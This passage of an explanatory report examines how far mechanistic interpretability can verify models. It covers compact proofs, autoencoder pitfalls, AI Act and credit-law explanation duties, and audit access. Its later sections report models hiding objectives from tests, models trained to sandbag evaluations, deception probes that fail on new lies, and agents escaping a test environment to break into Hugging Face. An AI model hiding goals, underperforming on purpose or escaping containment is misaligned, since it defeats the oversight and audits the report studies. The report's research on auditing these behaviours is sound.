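A third team settled much of the dispute with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation, because the explanation makes many of those checks unnecessary. A wrong or vague explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof has to hold for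 the actual weights.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copy what they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the networks.

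A proof that used part of the explanation needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It took about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95.3%. A shorter proof that relied on more of the explanation took $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

The guarantee weakens because an explanation never fits the network perfectly, and the proof has to assume the unexplained part does as much damage as it could. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points in a network that follows the explanation exactly. If the real network's deviations can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the correct answer still wins. But if there are three stages and each could reduce the lead by 2 points, the worst case is a 6-point reduction, and the proof guarantees nothing for that input, even if the deviations usually cancel out. Gross and colleagues regard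 this build-up of errors as a key obstacle and suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small in practice.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 100 networks that combine shuffles of five cards. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The researchers then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This explains why the neurons fit both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both earlier teams had described single neurons correctly but had not worked out how they combine.

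With the new account, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks deviated from the account. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 show the patterns the earlier teams reported.

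Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got results in the same direction as before. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation more convincingly than they can confirm it. Compact proofs have the opposite weakness. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that someone translated a partly correct explanation into a proof too pessimistically, as Wu and colleagues admit they may have done with cosets.

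None of this yet works for commercial models. Until recently, someone had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, an autoencoder that covers many layers at once, but the method is "not yet practically applicable to large models". In tests on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, though the method did produce useful guarantees for single MLP layers.

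Other researchers limit their claims to ones they can prove. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either confirms a precise claim about a small circuit or finds a counterexample. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) establishes bounds within which a finding about attention on one input also holds for similar inputs.

Size is one barrier to these proofs, and the need for a formal specification is another. Gross and colleagues can prove things about any behaviour that has one, such as "output the largest number", but "don't delete files that a colleague still needs" has no formal specification.

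### Sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines

Much of the evidence about large models comes from sparse autoencoders, which have done poorly on some basic checks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied them to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Lan and colleagues infer from this work that automated labelling can produce features that look interpretable even in such networks. One plausible reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar texts, so a feature can pick out texts about law without the network computing anything about law. A sensible label therefore isn't evidence of a mechanism unless the same procedure does clearly worse on a random network. Researchers have publicly disagreed about how much this result implies.

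Autoencoders can also fail the stability test. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds can produce different features from the same model, according to a 2025 paper by Song and colleagues, cited by Lan and colleagues. If a feature for "file still in use" appears with one seed and not with another, the auditor can't tell whether the agent has that concept or the feature is an artifact of the autoencoder's training.

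Another failure, called absorption, makes it hard to tell what an inactive feature means. A feature that seems to represent files in use might not activate for spreadsheets, because a narrower spreadsheet feature activates instead. Someone who relied on the first feature to detect files in use would miss the spreadsheets.

The crosscoder study measured how much such methods leave out. Replacing the story-writing model's activations with reconstructions preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions but only 13% of the last layer's. In a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 10% of what the full reconstruction achieved. The features therefore interact a great deal, and a list of separately labelled features omits those interactions. Adding a penalty on interactions during training raised the share retained from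 about 10% to 63%.

For practical use, the most important comparison is between autoencoders and linear probes, which take less compute and need only labelled examples. Google DeepMind's disappointing results on unfamiliar data came from this comparison. Barez and colleagues now list supervised probes among the baselines that a study should include whenever labels exist. Researchers can still use autoencoders to suggest hypotheses, since they can test those hypotheses by other means.

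### Guidelines for auditing a study

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Their leading example is the dispute over shuffles. They also give examples of pitfalls and matching checks.

| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| The study shows only favourable examples | Evaluate random or complete samples and report failures |
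| The explanation fails on wider data | Try altered inputs and data from other sources |
| The evidence is only correlational | Remove or patch the components |
| The result depends on the altered prompts used for patching | Repeat with several kinds of prompt |
| Backup pathways hide a component's role | Remove components in several combinations |
| A human-like story replaces a description of the computation | Describe what the components do, in testable terms |

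An invented medical study illustrates an audit. A model reads short descriptions of patients and marks possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim to have found the responsible components by activation patching. The auditors fix the exact model version and data, check that the altered descriptions still read naturally, and reproduce the main results. These checks pass, but the auditors find a problem with the score, which is the probability of the word "urgent".

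That score can mislead because a patch could raise the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4 by taking probability away from irrelevant words. The model would be no more likely to choose "urgent" over "non-urgent" than before. When the auditors instead measure the difference between the two logits, several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study's central claim until the researchers repeat the work with a better score.

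This is a persuasive example of a problem that an outside check can catch and a doctor reading the study probably wouldn't. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to be one consideration among many, and say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until it has been tried out and refined.

The shuffle networks suggest that this worry is serious. Chughtai and colleagues ran ablations and studied several groups, architectures and random seeds. Stander and colleagues tested specific predictions by intervening on 128 networks. Both studies would have passed several of the checks in the table. A competing explanation and a test strict enough to tell the explanations apart exposed the gaps. A checklist can include both as requirements, but researchers still have to come up with the explanation and the test.

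The proposals by Lan and colleagues and by Barez and colleagues share three authors, so their agreement that standards are needed is not independent support.

### Useful findings without a unique mechanism

A developer might object that none of this matters much if a finding works, for example if a probe reliably warns of the agent's dangerous deletions. Lan and colleagues consider a version of this objection and reply that somebody still has to define "works" and show that the test cases resemble real use. That demand is fair, but it is easier to meet than proving that a circuit is unique.

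The tiny Texas network shows how far the objection applies. Reading either $u$ or $v$ is enough to predict its output, but stopping it from recognising Texas requires finding both units, because the network works as before with one removed. Chughtai and colleagues' account of the shuffle networks was similarly good enough to predict most of the variation in one network's outputs, but it left out how the neurons produced those outputs.

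This kind of usefulness also has to be shown again for each new model. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task with different random seeds used different families of matrices, and concluded that interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand the others. A company that retrains its agent would therefore need new test cases for its old probe.

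## Whether mechanistic findings count as explanations under standards and law

A lender's compliance officer and an interpretability researcher may both say that they are explaining the same scorer, but their aims differ.

| | Explainability (standards sense) | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The reasons for a system's behaviour | The computation inside a trained network |
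| To whom | A given audience, such as applicants or inspectors | Mostly researchers and developers |
| What counts as success | The audience understands the reasons | Changes inside the network have the predicted effects |
| How much it covers | The whole system, including the software and rules around the model | One network, and usually one behaviour on a limited set of inputs |

An explanation can be understandable without being accurate, or the reverse. Applicants may understand a letter that attributes a decision to their debts, even though the decision was based on their postcode. A researcher may correctly describe every unit in the network and still have nothing that an applicant could follow.

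Mechanistic analysis also covers only the network, so it can miss reasons for a decision that arise elsewhere in the system. Suppose the lender's software rejects everyone under 21 before the application reaches the network. A 19-year-old is then refused because of age, but no analysis of the network could show this, because the network never processed the application.

### Whether the definition admits a circuit

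ISO and IEC define explainability relative to an audience, and auditors and developers are audiences just as applicants are. An auditor who learns that the toy network's second unit penalises debt payments above 1,000 euros has learned a cause of the refusal, because ISO/IEC's draft counts a step in the decision process as a possible cause. Mechanistic findings also fit the draft's definition of a post-hoc explanation, which covers any explanation built by analysing a model after training and doesn't restrict the analysis to inputs and outputs. In the draft's terms, an attribution graph for one prompt would be a local explanation, and Quirke and Barez's account of a whole addition network would be a global one.

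However, the definition doesn't require anybody to look inside the network. A lender can satisfy it with justifications, which need not reflect how the network works. A circuit diagram also wouldn't help a loan applicant understand the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues make a similar point about linear regression, a much simpler model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A skilled user can read such a model directly, but the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. They consider the model explainable only when somebody adds a way to communicate which weights mattered.

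This is a good objection to showing applicants the diagram, but it doesn't rule out telling them the finding. "The part of your debt payments above 1,000 euros counts against you twice" describes what the second unit adds, in words most applicants could follow. Whether the same can be done for a large language model depends on the behaviour. The addition circuit can be described in a few sentences, but Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying account for most of the prompts they tried.

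A harder problem is that explainability is a property of the system. If three specialists spend two months finding out why the agent deleted one folder, they may explain that deletion well, but it would be odd to call the agent explainable, since the next deletion could take another two months. Gyevnar and colleagues' own definition excludes this case because it requires the system to generate the explanation automatically along with its output. The ISO/IEC wording is looser and sets no limit on time or effort. The most sensible reading is probably that a mechanistic finding can be an explanation without making the system explainable.

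A mechanistic finding must also be true to count as a rationale, because a rationale must identify causes that affected the decision. Lan and colleagues warn that outsiders can't yet certify such findings. An auditor could therefore have a document that reads like a rationale but no good way to tell whether it is one.

### Two explanations of 36 + 59

The same terms apply to the two accounts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's own account, that it added the ones and carried the 1, expresses a justification because it is enough to pick 95 out of all possible answers. Lindsey and colleagues' account expresses a rationale because the parallel paths they traced contributed to the answer. Under the draft, both accounts count as explanations.

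The attribution graph showed only part of the network's computation, so the network may also have done some carrying. If so, the model's account would contain part of the rationale by luck. Nobody could tell this from the wording, because whether the account gives the rationale depends on what the network did.

The school method of carrying also cannot justify a wrong answer. If Claude had answered 85, there would still have been a rationale for that answer, such as an error on the path that estimates the size of the sum. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that justifies stopping for a pedestrian as the lawful and safe action. If the car had hit the pedestrian instead, investigators would need to know what happened in the system.

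### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

If the lender buys its scorer from a software company, the AI Act treats the company as the provider and the lender as the deployer. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

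A justification can be enough for this. The lender can interpret a score of 0.5 if it knows the pass mark is 1 and how often people with such scores default, and neither fact is about how the network works.

Because of the words "where applicable", Article 13 doesn't clearly oblige the company to build an explanation feature. But if the company builds one, the word "correct" could restrict how the instructions describe it. Suppose the scorer prints three reasons with each refusal, and the instructions describe these as the reasons the network relied on. If the postcode decided the case and the list omits it, the instructions are false. The company could avoid this problem by describing the list as policy reasons consistent with the decision. The article therefore seems to require faithful explanations only when the provider claims they are faithful.

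The Act's preamble goes further, stating that deployers should be able to understand how the system works (*Recital 72*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and a plain description of the scorer's inputs, outputs and limits might be enough to meet this aim. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as one way to help meet several parts of Article 13. The article itself never mentions weights or activations, and the only mechanisms it mentions are for collecting, storing and interpreting the system's logs.

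The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the lender's staff be able to interpret the scorer's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". These could include tools from mechanistic interpretability, but also SHAP. The duty applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the word "available" suggests that providers don't have to invent new tools. A justification may help staff check a decision, but on its own it wouldn't show them that the network had relied on the wrong thing. Interpreting the output correctly is a weaker requirement than giving a faithful account of the computation.

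A mechanistic finding would probably be more useful for another part of Article 14, under which overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and detect anomalies. For example, attributions for an ordinary applicant didn't reveal the network's extra penalty on debt payments above 2,000 euros. A developer who found the responsible unit could tell the lender's staff which refusals to check. Tests with high debt payments would also reveal the penalty, but only if somebody thought to run them.

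The same article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An impressive circuit diagram could make that bias worse. The ISO/IEC draft lists over-interpretation and information overload among its concerns about explanations.

Neither article binds the lender yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also exempts systems on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using its scorer in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to comply. It is less clear how the exemption applies if the lender only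 retrains the network on new data.

### Article 86 and the refused applicant

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system about decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

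The first part concerns the lender's procedure, which studying the network's internals cannot reveal. The lender might write that software scores every application, that staff review scores between 0.8 and 1.2, and that nobody reviewed this applicant's score of 0.5.

The meaning of "main elements of the decision" is less clear. Read literally, the phrase might cover a list of criteria from the lender's policy, in which case the letter about debts could comply. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The letter about debts doesn't, because it leaves out the postcode. BEUC's reading seems better, since a list that omits the deciding factor hardly gives the decision's main elements. Even on that reading, the article would only require the lender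 to name the right factors, not to explain how the network combined them.

It is debatable whether applicants can use this right today. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, and the July 2026 amending law did not change that date. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The lender could also invoke the exemption for older systems. The amending law's provisions on dates don't mention the conflict.

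Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. An opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 can still be useful even if data protection law already contains a right to explanation. For example, it covers decisions that a loan officer makes based on a score, whereas the main data protection rule concerns decisions made solely by automated means.

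### The Court of Justice on "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to explanation, and in 2023 Gyevnar and colleagues reported that no case law had yet settled its scope. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

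A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that a person in this position can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

The word "actually" seems to rule out a mere justification. If the postcode decided the case, a letter about the lender's debt policy describes a procedure the lender could have applied but didn't. On this point the judgment is stricter than the ISO/IEC draft, under which the letter is an acceptable explanation.

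The Court also held that sending the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Earlier official guidance, which Gyevnar and colleagues quote, had advised that companies need not give a complex mathematical explanation. After the judgment, a company that gives only such an explanation does not comply. A lender that sent an applicant only its network's weights, or an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes, would break the rule even if every number were correct.

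Instead, the Court suggested, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The same statement can be true of both versions of the toy network, although they compute the score differently. The "procedure actually applied" therefore seems to cover which data were used and how they affected the result, but not which units computed it.

An algorithm's internals could come up in a dispute over trade secrets. If a company claims that the information would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. That information could include the algorithm itself, but the judgment doesn't require anyone to analyse the algorithm's internal mechanism.

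Many applicants can already use this right. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Credit notices in the United States

The US rules are narrower and more exact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, either immediately or on request. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the regulation's official interpretation, the lender must name a factor that affected the decision even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

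The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a justification is not enough. The letter about debts fails if the postcode was a principal reason. But under the official interpretation, the lender need only name the factors, not describe how or why they counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

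The official interpretation does not require a particular method for choosing reasons, but it gives two examples for scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The invented figures below show how much this choice can affect the reported reasons.

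| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 52 |

The applicant falls short of those who just passed by 15 points on income and 20 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. If the comparison is with all applicants instead, the shortfalls are 25 and 22, and income becomes the main reason. Both methods comply. Shapley values also change with the choice of reference group, and knowing the network's internals would not settle whom to compare the applicant with.

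A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one first needs an attribution method. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A mechanistic analysis could help validate it, though for a scorer with a few dozen inputs it usually takes less work to change the inputs and see how the score changes.

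Such guidance can change quickly, as when the bureau withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the circular, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

### European standards on transparency and oversight

Harmonised standards are meant to turn Articles 13 and 14 into requirements that an assessor can check. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers transparency and human oversight, but it doesn't call for an account of a network's internal computations. For transparency, it calls for design solutions that let users understand a system's output, and for instructions that suit readers with different levels of expertise. For human oversight, it calls for measures that let people understand, monitor, interpret and influence the system's operation.

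The European standards committee JTC 21 has drafted a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. But as of October 2026, the only standard that gave a presumption of conformity was EN 18286, on quality management. A provider therefore could not yet rely on a harmonised standard to show that it meets Article 13 or 14. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the postponement of the high-risk rules as a chance to publish the missing standards. The July law that postponed those rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also newly requires the Commission to request standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and existing product law.

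Gyevnar and colleagues warned in 2023 that the proposed Act gave no guidance on how to certify algorithmic transparency. They also pointed out that many explanation tools are themselves AI systems under the Act's definition, and may be treated separately from the systems they explain. Mechanistic interpretability makes this problem worse because the transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used is itself a trained network, so an assessor who accepted its attribution graphs would be relying on a second network to explain the first. A useful standard would have to limit the transcoder's errors and require tests on the original model.

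### Demands that a mechanistic finding could meet

A true mechanistic finding could meet the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation for developers and auditors who can follow it. Each legal duty to applicants and deployers is harder to meet with the finding alone. An applicant needs a short letter, a deployer needs instructions, and overseers need working procedures as well as information.

The finding could serve as evidence for several of these duties. It could help a provider write correct instructions under Article 13, or help overseers recognise anomalies under Article 14. Under the GDPR and Regulation B, it could help a lender check that the reasons in a letter are the ones that decided the case. This support is modest for the loan scorer, because the lender can vary each input separately and observe the effect on the score.

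Mechanistic evidence could be more useful if the lender used a language model to read applicants' written accounts of their finances, because such text has no fixed list of factors. If the lender suspects that the model penalises people who write in a regional dialect, it can rewrite their letters in standard English and compare the results, but rewriting also changes the length, tone and perhaps the meaning. Finding an internal feature that responds to dialect, and showing by intervention that it lowers the score, would be evidence of a factor that no one had listed and that the model's stated reasons might omit. The lender would still need to test the intervention's side effects before drawing that conclusion.

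Some requirements concern human oversight and documentation rather than the network, so analyzing its circuits cannot show whether a loan officer reviewed a refusal, whether staff can stop the scoring system, or whether the instructions name the right provider.

Companies may nevertheless have to give others access to their technology. Under the July 2026 amendments, a company that supplies a model for another company's high-risk system must generally agree in writing on the information and technical access the other company needs to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, can also order access to some AI systems and explanations of them. This power covers most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it could cover the file-deleting agent if one company built both. The provision granting this power doesn't specify whether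 "access" includes weights and activations, or whether an "explanation" must describe a mechanism.

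## Mechanistic findings as evidence in audits

Suppose the company behind the file-deleting agent claims the agent spares folders still in use, and gives an auditor a probe as proof. To count as audit evidence, the probe needs a stated criterion, such as how accurate it must be and on which folders. Someone independent of the company must be able to repeat the test and get the same result. The result must also be relevant to the claim, but a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the agent acts on what the probe detects.

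Lan and colleagues cite biology's MIAME rules as a precedent for guidelines on mechanistic studies. These rules list the minimum details needed to interpret and repeat a study of gene activity. Lan and colleagues also want auditors to track the assumptions, experiments and other claims behind each conclusion. An auditor could then see what else no longer holds if one of these turns out to be wrong.

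### Levels of access

The access a company grants also limits what an auditor can check. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish five kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Paired loan applications that differ only in the postcode |
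| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | A search for harmful prompts, guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy its weights | Probes, activation patching, further training |
| White-box | The weights, activations and everything else in the model | The same tests on the auditor's own copy |
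| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a bias back to the data |

Mechanistic interpretability requires at least de facto white-box access. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, is separate, since an auditor can have all the weights and none of the training data, or the reverse.

Companies worry that auditors will leak model weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their code through an interface that keeps the weights hidden, hosting them on site, or binding them with confidentiality agreements. On-site work has a precedent in nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

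They illustrate what white-box access could add with a chatbot that may tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Black-box tests can only collect examples of this. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. The reasoning is good, but the condition is hard to meet because a failed linear probe doesn't rule out a representation that some other classifier could read, and a capable model will usually represent what its user has just said, whether or not it panders.

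An audit doesn't always need more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, partly because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each resource adds. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger auditing model reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This difference is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs.

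But when a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to some other input, auditors who saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the internals helped a lot. For the loan scorer, this suggests that paired applications are enough to measure discrimination if the lender is honest, but that an auditor who suspects tampering needs access to the model's internals.

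### The argument that rules outrun tests

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators are relying on the wrong kind of evidence.

1. Rules written since 2019 presume evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives, show no early signs of escaping human control, and have only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
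2. The evidence these rules accept consists mainly of behavioural tests and documents.
3. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so the record can't show that the property is absent.
4. Evidence from inside the model is needed to show this, and independent evaluators usually lack the access to get it.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule assumes evaluators have and the access they actually have. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when no independent party can reproducibly check it or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

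The step about identical records is correct for a model that hides the property perfectly. For other models, a clean record is worth something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden objective, and the tests would expose one 80% of the time. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.02.$$

If the agent conceals the objective perfectly, the tests never expose it and the probability stays at 10%. The value of the tests therefore depends on how often they would catch a model like this one, and auditors usually don't know that rate.

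Seth and Sankarapu contrast such absence claims with bounded claims, which a tester can break into measurable parts. "Approval rates in these two districts differ by less than 3 percentage points" is a bounded claim, and behavioural tests are enough to check it. Behavioural tests can also show that a capability is present, because one demonstration is enough. "The agent has no aim of concealing its mistakes" is an absence claim. So is "the model can't help anyone make a bioweapon", since a model could underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors couldn't reliably identify models trained to underperform, though probes were more useful than output-only methods.

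### Twenty-one instruments

The claim about what the rules presume is the weakest part of the argument. It is based on a table of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, 17 of which Seth and Sankarapu count as new since the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. They mark an instrument green if independent evaluators can already check the claims it presumes, amber if evaluators can check them partly or could check them with better access, and red if evaluators would need access that nobody yet provides at scale.

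Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, is rated amber. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is rated red. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework is the only one rated partly green, because it mostly calls for bounded claims.

According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu infer the absence claims because they argue that the report would be meaningless unless the developer could establish them. They rate the law red because of this inference. If they had compared only the evidence the law accepts with the access evaluators have, as their formal definition of the gap suggests, they would have found little or no gap.

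The law also seems to require less in practice than they suppose. Goyal and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required third parties to assess safety.

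Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge other weaknesses. Part of their coding is normative, because it depends on what evaluators should be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 entries, including Article 55 and SB 53, against the legal texts, and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They concede that some regulators may have deliberately required a responsible process rather than proof of a result. Both work at a company, Lexsi Labs, and present their work as a position paper rather than a neutral survey.

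The entry for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one of those based on secondary sources. Seth and Sankarapu classify the Code as accepting behavioural evidence, but their classification doesn't establish whether the Code mentions interpretability or white-box access.

Their narrower point holds despite these problems. Clean behavioural tests alone don't establish a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective.

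### A pilot with numerical thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot for mechanistic evidence, which they don't want to make compulsory yet. In the pilot, a developer claims that "the model reliably does X in context C", for example that it refuses detailed requests for help in making bioweapons. The developer then supplies three kinds of internal evidence along with the usual refusal rates.

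| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt is one the model should refuse | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Ablation (removing components) | The model needs these components in order to refuse | A fall in the refusal rate of 1.5 standard deviations |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit arose during that training | Any positive difference |

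An independent verifier repeats each test in a secure enclave, a computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. The verifier and the developer agree on the computing budget beforehand, but the developer can't negotiate lower thresholds. The verifier publishes the result even if the tests fail.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

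$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Suppose a lie detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. The lie has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that always ranks honest answers above lies gets 0.

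A fairly small effect can meet the ablation threshold. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between batches, removing the components has to lower the rate by only 6 points, to 84%. The components would then contribute to refusals, but the model would still refuse most harmful requests without them.

A bigger problem is that the pilot doesn't cover the claims that motivated it. It covers only claims that a verifier can decide using a set of test cases, such as that the model refuses bioweapons requests. These are close to bounded claims. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be decided this way, because nobody knows which cases would reveal one.

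The pilot would also be hard to run in full. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe both full patching of the largest models and the before-and-after comparison as aspirational. The comparison requires access to the model from before safety training.

### Deception probes outside their training data

The 0.95 threshold comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Seth and Sankarapu report that the study's probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

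Even an accurate probe could produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose the file-deleting agent writes 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive ones and flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. That error rate might be acceptable if people review every alarm, but an alarm alone would be poor evidence that the agent had lied.

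More seriously, probes often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open language models using cases where the model was instructed to lie. With the most data and access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but 0.67 on other kinds of lies. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer than it normally would, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.49. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original kind.

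The benefit of access to internal layers was similarly limited. On the original kind of lie, access to one layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. On new kinds of lies, access to internal layers sometimes lowered the AUROC.

Other studies support this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on others, so it tended to rank truth and lies in the wrong order. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also warns that a nearly perfect probe can do worse than chance on other data.

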